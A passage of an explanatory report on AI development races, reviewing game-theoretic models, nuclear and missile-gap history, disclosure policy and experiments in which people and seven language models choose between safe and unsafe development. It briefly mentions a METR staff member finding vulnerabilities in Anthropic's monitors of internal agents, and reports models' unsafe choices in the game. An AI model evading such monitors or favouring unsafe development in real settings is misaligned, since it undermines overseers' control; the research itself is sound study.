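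### When the leader races first and pauses later

The firms' willingness to pause also depends on how far above the threshold they are. In the constant-hazard case, two tied firms pause only if the threshold will reach them within about 0.12 time units. If it will take longer, a pause means too long a period of slow growth and continued danger, so they race forever. Firms that would have paced if they had started at the threshold can therefore end up never pacing because they raced past it.

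A leader may also race for a while and then pause if the hazard rises gradually with distance above the threshold. Just above the threshold, a little more capability adds profit but not much danger, so the leader keeps going until the extra danger is no longer worth it. Then it stops and lets the follower catch up. In the paper's illustration, the follower draws level while both firms are still above the threshold. They pause together until safety reaches them and then pace. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the leader has no reason to delay a pause, so if it is ever going to pause, it does so at once.

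A leader that is racing today may still intend to pause, so an outside observer can't tell from its current speed whether it will ever stop. It would help to know how quickly the leader thinks risk is rising and how it expects its rival to respond.

Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress, higher risk and more patient firms all favour pacing. In the constant-hazard case, the outcome depends heavily on the speed of safety progress, *g*. Permanent pacing is impossible if *g* is below 0.1, both pacing and racing are possible between 0.1 and 0.55, and racing is no longer an equilibrium above 0.55. The example sets *g* at 0.5, so a modest improvement in safety research would rule out racing.

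Strategies with memory, such as a threat to race forever once a rival stops pacing, don't make permanent pacing any easier in the main model. The threat works only if both firms prefer pacing together to racing together, which is the same condition as before. Memory does make other bargains possible. When the firms are patient enough and the risk is moderate, they can take turns developing, and both earn more than they would by pacing but face more danger.

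### How long a developer can hide its progress

Restraint is harder to maintain if a firm can race in secret. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a new capability stays hidden and has no effect for a fixed deployment delay. Both firms start out pacing. If one begins to race, the other doesn't notice until the delay has passed. The second firm then races too, but the first already has a lead and keeps it.

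Below the lower cutoff, restraint can't last, however short the deployment delay. At or above the upper cutoff, it can last with any delay. Between the cutoffs, it can last only if the delay is short enough, provided that the hazard always stays below the upper cutoff. The constant hazard of 0.9 meets this last condition, but the paper's own example doesn't, because its hazard keeps rising with distance.

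With that hazard and a delay of *L*, the value of secretly starting to race is

$$B(L) = \frac{1}{2.4} - \left(\frac{1}{2.4} - \frac{1}{2.9}\right)e^{-2.4L}$$

Racing in secret is worth 0.345 with no delay, the same as racing together, and its value rises towards 0.417 as the delay grows. Pacing is worth 0.40. The two are equal when the delay, *L*, is about 0.61, so restraint can't last if the delay is longer. At that point the secret racer would be 0.30 units ahead. The 0.61 limit is also a new calculation from the paper's formula. It falls to 0.35 if the hazard is 0.8 and to 0.09 if the hazard is 0.6.

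A time unit is the time a racing firm takes to add one unit of capability. In the example, the profits of two firms racing side by side grow 2.7-fold in that time. If a time unit were a year, the longest workable delay would be about seven months. But the firms would then value a dollar of next year's profit at only 5 cents, and racing would carry a 59% chance of disaster within the year. If they discounted profits at a more ordinary 10% a year, a time unit would be 30 years and the longest delay would be 18 years. The example shows that the delay has a limit and what affects that limit, but not how many months a real company could keep a model internal.

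The result does give firms a reason to be open about their internal models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm could let an outside organisation, such as the evaluation group METR, track its internal research. Rivals would then find out sooner if it started racing. Each firm would have less to gain from cheating, so both could benefit from agreeing to monitoring.

### Counting a lead in months

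In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety improves at a fixed rate without either firm devoting resources to it. A real developer has to decide how much of its computing power to use for safety research, without knowing how much protection that research will provide. Gan studies this problem in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

He treats a lead as the most months a developer can be late to any capability milestone without a rival overtaking it. In his scenario this is 12 months, the time a rival would need to catch a leader that had stopped. Because the limit applies to every milestone, a developer that fell 15 months behind schedule halfway through would have exceeded the limit even if it was only 10 months late at the end, since the rival could have overtaken it in between.

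In this model, as in Gan's model of rival countries, a developer at full speed takes 18 months to get from automated software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts. Along the way, it runs a 75% risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. It uses half of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. These figures are the AI Futures Project's judgements or Gan's assumptions, and Gan notes that the median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are only 5% to 10%.

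He measures danger as a monthly hazard with two sources. One is operating a system at its current capability, which adds danger for as long as the system exists. The other is moving to a more capable system that nobody yet understands. Slowing down increases the first danger and spreads the second over more months without reducing it. A slowdown is therefore worthwhile only if it brings some further benefit. In most cases that benefit is safety research, because both dangers shrink as the developer learns more about safety.

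A regulator in this scenario wants to promise that the monthly hazard across the industry will not exceed about 0.049, equivalent to a 4.8% chance of catastrophe per month, and that no milestone will be more than 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final system would create a hazard about 57 times that limit, so safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the full reduction would take 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months, the normal 18 plus the lead of 12.

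That calculation relies on an estimate of how productive safety research is, because nobody has measured it. Gan infers the estimate from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If the true productivity is less than 57% of this estimate, the necessary research takes more than 30 months, and no plan can keep both promises.

### Learning first

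Gan also finds a plan that works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the estimate. The developer uses all its computing power for safety research for the first 12 months, then follows its original development schedule a year late. The supply of computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it rather than half. The developer can use the rest for more safety research.

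This plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe if productivity is 0.69 and 2% if the estimate is right. Customers get nothing for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received. If the regulator can be confident that productivity is at least as high as the estimate, a version with 7.5 months of initial safety work reduces customers' loss to 4.1% and leaves an 8% risk. Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

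The required productivity is higher when the lead is shorter. The 12-month figures below are Gan's, and the others come from putting shorter leads into his formulas.

| Usable lead | Lowest productivity at which any plan could work | Productivity at which learning first works |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| 6 months | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 8 months | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 12 months | 0.57 | 0.69 |

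A regulator that believed it had a 12-month lead but had only six months would need safety research to be about a third more productive than planned for the learning-first plan to succeed.

### Choosing which promise to risk

If safety research turns out to be less productive than expected, a regulator that insists on the ceiling has to accept more delay. In one of Gan's simulations, a developer that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling uses 12 months of lead if research is as productive as estimated, 25 months if it is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A real leader would probably lose its lead long before then.

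A regulator can instead fix how the developer divides its computing power. The developer then reaches each milestone on a predictable date, but nobody knows in advance how much risk will remain. This suits a leader that is more worried about being overtaken than about exceeding a particular level of risk.

Slowing down can even be harmful if safety research achieves nothing. Gan finds that, in that case, a rule giving 25% of computing power to safety and 7.7% to capability research would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The developer would operate each dangerous system for longer without learning how to make it safer.

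A 12-month pause at the very beginning would lower the risk by 4.7 points, even if nobody learned anything from it. The early systems are relatively safe to keep running, and the developer would return with more computing power and move through the later, more dangerous stages faster. Gan warns that this result assumes moving faster doesn't make each step more dangerous. If it does, as critics of pauses fear, a pause could backfire.

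### When to spend the months

In Gan's scenario, time spent on safety is generally worth more early on, because new safety knowledge protects every later system and the early systems aren't very dangerous to operate. A pause that keeps safety research at its usual level lowers the risk only if it begins by month 15.9 of the 18. After that, the current system is already dangerous, and little development is left for new knowledge to protect.

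Waiting to pause can be better if more capable models make safety research more productive and early findings become outdated. If productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge loses its value, the best time to begin a 12-month pause is month 9.2. The remaining risk is then 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause, so the gain from perfect timing is small.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety improves at the same speed whether or not the leader pauses, which sometimes gives the leader a stronger reason to delay. In Gan's scenario, the developer has to move computing power into safety research to get most of the benefit of a pause. So a leader that believes its own work is the main source of safety progress has more reason to pause early than one that is waiting for progress elsewhere.

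The follower may also add to the danger. In his paper on agreements between countries, Gan includes a follower that keeps racing while the leader slows down. He finds that some rules, including a monthly ceiling and a requirement that the developer use older models for its research, lower the risk from the leader but raise the total risk. Both cause most of their delay late in development, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability. Giving fixed shares of computing power to safety and customers spreads the delay more evenly.

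### Unknown leads and wasted months

A leader rarely knows how many months ahead it is, which is one objection to treating its lead as time it can use up. Estimates of how far Chinese developers lag, for example, vary widely and depend mostly on public models. Slowing down also shrinks the lead, so even if the leader stays in front, the follower would later need less time to catch up. A leader that plans a 12-month pause could discover after six months that its rival has already caught up.

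The leader can pause for only the months of lead it is confident it has. If it pauses at the start of Gan's scenario and moves its computing power from capability research to safety, his formula gives a remaining risk that falls from 75% at full speed to 55% after a three-month pause, 37% after six months and 15% after twelve. These figures assume that his estimate of productivity is right, but they show that a leader can gain a lot without using its whole lead. It can also start with a short pause and extend it if the follower turns out to be further behind.

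The other part of the objection is harder to answer. Even a leader with months to spare may not use them for safety. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause leaves a 15% risk if the developer moves its computing power from capability research to safety. The risk is 40% if safety research stays at its usual level, and his formula gives about 57% if all computing power goes to serving customers. A company under pressure from investors might well choose to serve customers, because it would earn more during the pause.

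Gan's model doesn't include the follower's decisions, and he assumes that developers follow the rules and that outside assessors can measure the hazard. A regulator can check how many chips a company uses and whether it is using them to train a model or serve it to customers, but it has more difficulty telling safety research from capability research. A company could label a project as safety work even if it mainly made the next model more capable.

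An outside evaluator with access to the company's internal work could help with this and could also help detect the hidden racing that worries Fudenberg and Koh. It could look at what researchers are doing and whether the company's most capable internal model is still improving. If that model kept improving during a supposed safety pause, the company would be using its lead for something other than safety.

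## Allowing for what each side knows about the gap

A leader that thinks it is behind may rush out a system it had time to test, and a follower that wrongly thinks it has almost caught up may cut back on safety for a win that is out of reach. Publishing every developer's position would correct such mistakes, but it could also reveal to two rivals that they are so close that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

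### Giving up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level always wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its project has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that hits everyone. A team gets 1 for a safe win, 0 for a disaster and 1 − *e* for a rival's safe win, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

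The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with dropping precautions. If µ is 1, the weakest team can make up for any shortage of skill by dropping its precautions, but if µ is 3, it often can't.

The teams play under one of three information conditions. With public information, every team knows every team's capability. With private information, each knows only its own. With no information, a team doesn't know its own capability either. A company could be in this position if it knows its staff and budget but not how hard AI is to build or which route will work.

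With public information, the most capable team wins, and its safety level depends on Δ, its lead over the second team:

$$s_{\text{leader}} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

Suppose enmity is 0.4 and the lead is 0.1, so the formula gives a safety level of 0.25. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.15, and winning would then be worth about 0.15 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, so the follower has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would gain by overtaking. The leader therefore accepts a 75% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.3 it accepts 25%, and with a lead of 0.4 or more it takes no risk.

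Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average risk in each condition. For two teams, the formulas produce these figures:

| Enmity | µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0% | 7% | 13% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Having no information is always safest, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race or just add danger to a race it would have won anyway.

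Whether private or public information is safer depends on µ and enmity. With private information, only weak teams take risks, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. With public information, the winner is reckless whenever the teams are close, even if both are strong. As µ rises, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close, so private information becomes safer. Public information can be safer when µ and enmity are low, although the paper is best known for its conclusion that information makes races more dangerous.

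### When a small lead doesn't guarantee victory

A slightly better project doesn't always finish first. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore add luck to a race between two states. Each state's performance is still its capability minus its safety level, but a state that performs better by an amount *d* wins only with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-m\,d)}$$

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 50% chance of winning if *m* is 0, 65% if it is 6 and 88% if it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer always wins, and the model becomes the same as Armstrong and colleagues'.

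Disclosing the gap makes rivals compete less if they are far apart, but leads them to cut safety to get ahead if they are close. The paper solves the public-information case by computer. The figures below are new calculations from its equations, with enmity at 0.9, and show the chance of disaster once both states know the gap.

| Decisiveness | Tied | Leader ahead by 0.5 | Leader ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
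| 2 | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 6 | 63% | 46% | 10% |
| No luck at all | 100% | 44% | 0% |

When decisiveness is 6, learning that the gap is large benefits everyone, but learning that the rivals are tied is very harmful. When it is 2, cutting corners gains so little that even tied rivals take full precautions.

"Compete less" mostly describes the leader. When decisiveness is 6 and the lead is 1, the leader takes full precautions, but the follower chooses a safety level of only 0.30. The risk is low because the follower wins just 15% of the time and, in the basic model, a loser can't cause a disaster. If a follower can do damage while losing, such as through careless internal use of its systems, disclosing a large gap is less reassuring.

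Emery-Xu and colleagues also solve a version in which the loser's precautions count. Both sides then take less care, because each side's care partly benefits its rival. With no information and an enmity of 0.9, a state whose precautions count for only half of overall safety cuts its safety level by up to 45%.

### Public or private information

In the paper's main example (enmity 0.9, µ 1.44), private information is more dangerous than public information when decisiveness is below 6, except at very low values, where neither carries any risk. Public information is more dangerous when decisiveness is above 6.

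When information is public and the race is highly decisive, the leader gives up just enough safety to stay barely ahead. Once luck plays a larger part, that thin margin no longer secures the win, so there is less reason to give up safety for it, and both states quickly become more careful. When information is private, the two states usually end up further apart in performance, so a little more luck hardly changes their chances and they change their behaviour more slowly.

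This explains most of the apparent conflict with the older paper. Armstrong and colleagues studied only the extreme case in which luck plays no part, where public information is most likely to do harm. In their summary of the research, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that there is no information hazard "unless the race is highly decisive". Even in that case, the harm depends on the other quantities. With the values from the main example, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% whether information is private or public.

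The two papers agree that it is at least as safe when nobody knows any developer's capability as when each developer knows only its own. But a developer can't choose to be ignorant of its own work, so in practice the choice is between private and public information.

An assessor therefore needs an estimate of decisiveness, and nobody knows how to measure it. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how certain people are about what further work will achieve. In May 1939 a French physicist estimated that an atomic bomb would need 44 tons of uranium-235, and in February 1940 two physicists in Britain estimated a pound or two. With so much uncertainty, nobody could tell what a small advantage was worth. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of the path to a bomb, and Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the race as more decisive from then on.

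According to the paper, a race is also likely to be highly decisive when a new technology is the next version of an existing one. That describes AI companies that train ever larger models by known methods. But a company that loses one round can usually still sell its product and try again. In their summary, the researchers note that leading AI labs were publishing capability results while still investing heavily in safety, which suggests that the labs didn't see their race as very decisive. The labs have since become more secretive, so this evidence is weaker now. The researchers also warn against relying too much on any single model, including their own.

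### The fear of a German bomb

German scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled to Britain and America feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the American research in Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence from Germany and assumed that German physicists knew what his own team knew.

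That same month, Germany decided against a full bomb programme. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken races, explains that German officials expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and needed the workers and materials elsewhere. A small research project on reactors continued.

The United States did the opposite and built an enormous industry. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that it spent $15 million on the bomb in the three years to September 1942 and $1.8 billion in the next three. About 500,000 people worked on the project at some point.

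British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German atomic bomb programme was making no real progress. General Groves, who ran the American project, replied in January 1944 that the evidence was indirect and he couldn't rely on it. In November 1944 an American scientific team following the Allied armies found that Germany had no bomb and wasn't close to one, and it confirmed this the next spring. The American project continued, now with Japan as the target. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter in 1939 urging President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

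### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October. In November a report to President Eisenhower warned that the United States was falling behind in missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

American agencies disagreed about the size of the gap. A CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), records their forecasts from the previous year. The Army and Navy expected 50 Soviet missiles to be ready for launch in mid-1961, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200. Their forecasts for mid-1963 were 200, 400 and 700.

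In September 1961 new evidence led the intelligence agencies to cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25 (*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). Their June estimate was still 50 to 100, although some accounts date the correction to that month. A senior defence official told the public about the correction in October. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at RAND, later put the true number at four, against about 40 American missiles.

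Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965. They read the episode as a failed attempt to create public information. Khrushchev hoped that Americans would give up if they thought they were far behind, but he offered no proof. The Americans had to guess, and they guessed that they were weak. A side that thinks it is weak takes more risks.

By contrast, anyone with a radio could check the Soviet claim to have launched Sputnik, and the United States was in fact close behind. Eisenhower had not made speed a priority, but after the launch he gave the American satellite programme more urgency, and the first American satellite reached orbit four months after Sputnik.

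### What the two mistakes can show

In both cases the leader thought it might be the follower and acted accordingly. The Americans took more than two years to accept that Germany had no bomb programme, and almost four to discover that there was no missile gap. This was partly because failing to find a rival's programme doesn't prove that there isn't one. Groves could always say that the Germans had hidden theirs. An AI company that suspects a rival of having a much better internal model faces the same difficulty.

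The effect of the mistakes is harder to judge. Both programmes continued after the truth came out, and the United States built most of its thousand missiles after September 1961. The false beliefs helped to start or speed up the programmes, but other motives kept them going. The cases also don't show that the people involved were foolish, because the American and German nuclear programmes were in similar positions until the middle of 1942, and a German bomb would have been a catastrophe for the Allies.

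The cases also don't show that governments usually overestimate their rivals, since people remember them because the fear was false. American officials once expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, and it took four years. In the years after the missile gap, American intelligence underestimated the number of Soviet launchers by about as much as it had overestimated it before, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*. The missile case is also about how many weapons each side built, so it offers little evidence on whether a false belief makes a developer skip safety tests.

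### Revealing results and revealing methods

When a follower learns that a rival has a capability, it revises its beliefs about the gap and about what is possible. If it also learns how the rival achieved the capability, the gap itself narrows.

Knowing that something is possible can be valuable even without knowing how it was done. Ord argues that one of the most important atomic secrets was that a bomb was feasible. Before Hiroshima, a government could spend a fortune and end up with nothing. Afterwards, it knew that enough money and effort would produce a weapon. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately. OpenAI's release of its first reasoning model, o1, may have had a similar effect on its rivals.

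Learning the leader's methods helps the follower do the work. Spies told the Soviet Union in 1943 that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb, which it might otherwise not have learned until 1945. Ord reports that historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years, though *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* considers the gain slight.

The two kinds of knowledge also work together. In 1940 American physicists openly published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. The method was available to the Soviets, but they didn't realize that it led to a bomb until their spies told them about plutonium three years later.

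In Armstrong and colleagues' model, leaked methods are dangerous because they shrink the lead. If enmity is 0.4 and both teams know the gap, a leak that cuts the lead from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the risk of disaster from 25% to 75%. In Stafford and colleagues' model, catching up can make a follower safer, because it understands the technology better and no longer needs to gamble. The effect of a leak depends on whether the method helps the follower control the system or only make it more powerful.

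Secrecy can reveal information too. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing, and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. Later they compared two editions of the American government's Smyth Report. The second left out a sentence about reactor poisoning, which can shut a reactor down, and they inferred from the omission that the problem was important.

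Ord thinks that even a project as well guarded as Los Alamos, the main American bomb laboratory, would lose key ideas to rivals within about two months to two years. So a leader planning to pause for safety work shouldn't assume that secrecy will protect its lead for the whole pause.

### What to reveal, and to whom

AI developers may soon make more of their progress in private. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, while 20% expected a public release. Some also thought that leaks and boasting would reveal part of this progress, which would leave rivals relying on rumours.

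A developer with a large lead has good reason to reveal its size if rivals can check the claim and aren't desperate enough to gamble, but one that is barely ahead in a decisive race has good reason not to. If leaders publish only large leads, though, rivals will soon take silence as a sign of a small one. A company can avoid this by fixing a reporting schedule before it knows what the results will be. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests reporting test scores for internal models after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model doesn't cover the choice of whether to reveal a lead, because it takes what each side knows as given.

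Regulators need some information that rivals don't. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company publicly reports shifting a large amount of computing power to internal use, its competitors may respond by speeding up their own automated research. They propose giving such figures to regulators, or to outside evaluators under confidentiality agreements, and publishing only summaries. Companies could also tell auditors how an internal model is related to public ones before telling everyone else.

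Capability methods are the information a leader has least reason to share with rivals, but evaluators may need to know some of them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of disclosure. For training data, the minimal level is a general description with a list of topics and websites the company left out. More detail helps evaluators judge what a model may have learned, but sharing it also creates another place it could be stolen from.

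Safety methods are better candidates for sharing with rivals, provided the improvement is large enough not to tempt everyone into releasing stronger systems. Evaluators can help by testing whether the methods work. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Rivals also want to know whether the leader is still developing at full speed, but they may not find out for some time. Fudenberg and Koh, for example, assume that rivals can observe internal capabilities only after a deployment delay. An outside evaluator could tell them sooner, without revealing the leader's test scores or methods. Rivals would have to trust the evaluator, so giving them a say in choosing it would help.

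## Checking the predictions against experiments

Formal models differ on who takes the most risks in a race. Stafford and colleagues predict that a capable follower will gamble, while in many models of patent races the follower gives up. Companies rarely explain why they skipped a safety test, so these predictions are hard to check against company behaviour alone. In an experiment, researchers can record every choice and pay participants according to the result.

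### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them to play companies in a technology race. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

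If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point per round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split it.

The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Tied players faced the same kind of risk, but a player that lost the race faced none.

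The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting any data, and the data supported neither. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict their Unsafe choices.

| Maximum risk | Average earnings if both always choose Safe | Average earnings if both always choose Unsafe | Participants' Unsafe choices after round one |
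|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Participants seem to have been more willing to choose Unsafe at 10%, but the researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. Once the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were no longer significant.

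### What predicted an Unsafe choice

The researchers then looked for patterns they hadn't registered in advance, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The most consistent predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round, with a coefficient of about 0.6 in the most detailed regressions. For a player who had just chosen Safe and would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, a coefficient of that size raises the chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

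This result is fairly robust, but its size depends on the method. The coefficient falls to 0.28 in the type of regression the researchers originally registered, which gives each pair its own baseline rate, and it narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that each choice depends on the whole history of the race, so the coefficient doesn't measure how much one Unsafe choice causes another.

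People who chose Unsafe in the first round were somewhat more likely to choose it again later, though this effect is also not statistically significant in the most detailed regression. Most of the variation in individual choices remains unexplained.

The evidence on race position is weaker than the title suggests. When both players chose Safe in the previous round, each step of lead lowers the log-odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.296 in a regression that includes first-round choices (p = 0.048) and by 0.238 in one that leaves them out (p = 0.113). Only the first estimate is significant at the 5% level. It implies that if level players choose Unsafe half the time, a player one step behind does so 57% of the time and a player one step ahead 43%.

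Position has a different effect after an Unsafe choice. The regressions include interaction terms, which let the effect of position depend on both players' last choices. If a player chose Unsafe and its rival chose Safe, the slope is −0.296 + 0.466 = +0.170, so players who are further ahead choose Unsafe more often. The other slopes are calculated the same way.

| Previous round | Effect of each step of lead, including first-round choices | Effect without them |
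|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.30 | −0.24 |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.21 | +0.25 |

The 0.466 is itself significant (p = 0.011), so the evidence that the effect of position varies is stronger than the evidence that followers are generally less safe. Participants chose Unsafe more than half the time, so the positive slopes apply to most of their decisions. A single slope estimated for all situations was slightly positive and not significant.

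Falling behind may still have a real effect that these figures don't show. A player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their rival, so many leaders were inclined to choose Unsafe anyway. First-round choices roughly measure that inclination, and including them lowers all four slopes, as one would expect if this inclination were masking some caution among leaders.

Even a clear effect wouldn't distinguish Stafford and colleagues' gambling follower from one that has stopped trying to win, because both should choose Unsafe in this game. A follower that still hopes to win needs the extra half-step. One that has given up still earns more per round by choosing Unsafe, and a loser can't suffer a setback.

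The title's claim that falling behind "drives" unsafe development is too strong for this evidence. A title about people copying their rivals would fit the results better.

### A model of players who copy each other

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, in which players imitate strategies that earn more. It extends the model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), where players always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or start Safe and then copy their rival's last move. The earlier model predicts that when the final prize is very large and Unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, Unsafe play will spread if the risk is below 78%, even though everyone would be better off choosing Safe at any risk above 33%. People in the 60% and 90% groups behaved almost identically, although the model predicts that Unsafe play will spread only at the lower risk.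 This is only a rough test of the model, because the experiment's prize was much smaller relative to the earnings per round than the model assumes.

The new model adds a fourth strategy, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the other player. With a single Unsafe move, it can beat a player that always chooses Safe. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, that move puts it half a step ahead for the rest of the race and carries only a 10% risk of a setback. It earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 if it had also played Safe throughout. Always choosing Safe is therefore never an equilibrium in this model.

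At a maximum risk of 90%, the equilibrium strategy is to start with Safe and then copy the rival, partly because finishing second can earn more points than winning. Against a rival that always chooses Unsafe, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind and earns about 17 points on average without risking a setback. The rival wins the race but averages about 12 points.

When players strongly imitate success, the model predicts that they will choose Unsafe 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. People's behaviour changed far less as the risk rose. To fit the data, the researchers had to assume that players pay very little attention to earnings. In the best-fitting version, a player comparing its strategy with one that earns 50 points more has only a 62% chance of switching, compared with 50% if it chose at random.

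That fit only weakly supports the model. If all four strategies were equally common, players would choose Unsafe half the time, so a version of the model with enough randomness will produce rates close to those observed, whatever the risk. The researchers also chose the fourth strategy after seeing how people played.

The model explains how copying can keep Unsafe play going among people who don't especially like risk. But it adds nothing to the evidence on falling behind, because none of its four strategies depends directly on race position.

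### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 a larger team that included both experimenters had seven language models play the same game and compared them with the human participants (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). Each model played against a copy of itself, and software calculated the moves and payoffs.

The models' average rates of Unsafe choices over the first five rounds ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, but they behaved differently. In a statistical analysis of what predicted each choice, the rival's last move had 48% of the weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Race position had 14% of the weight for people, which suggests that it mattered less to them than their rival's last move.

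Some models responded to the maximum risk much more than people did. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when it was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Gemini-3-Flash's rate of Unsafe choices fell from 100% to 54% as the maximum risk rose, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12% and 15%. Two players who both chose as Claude Opus 5 did would earn more than two who both made the opposite choices, because always choosing Unsafe earns slightly more than always choosing Safe at 10% and much less at 90%.

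People also varied much more than copies of any one model. Pham and colleagues grouped the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players. All of Claude Opus 5's races fell into two of them. A simulation of a race with many copies of one model could therefore match the human average and still miss most of the ways people play.

The researchers also ran races among three, four or five companies, using GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. With no added instructions about risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when in the lead and 33% when last. When told to play an executive who liked taking risks, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when in the lead and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues think this reversal happened because choosing Unsafe often had put those players in the lead. Position made little difference for GPT-5.4-nano.

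Instructions affected the models' choices far more than position did. Changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's attitude to risk had almost no correlation with Unsafe play (−0.015). The two aren't equivalent, because the researchers measured people's attitude as a trait before the game, whereas the description given to a model is close to an order.

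Adding competitors had no consistent effect on the Unsafe rate. GPT-5-nano's rate was 16% with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. The payoffs in each round also changed with the number of companies, so we can't tell from these figures whether larger races are more dangerous.

It isn't clear how well the seven models understood the game. The team's detailed comprehension test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that wasn't one of the seven. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. A stronger model might do much better, but making legal moves doesn't prove that it understands the game. The results are better evidence of how particular models respond to particular prompts than of how companies or people behave in a race.

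### Risk-taking by those behind in sport

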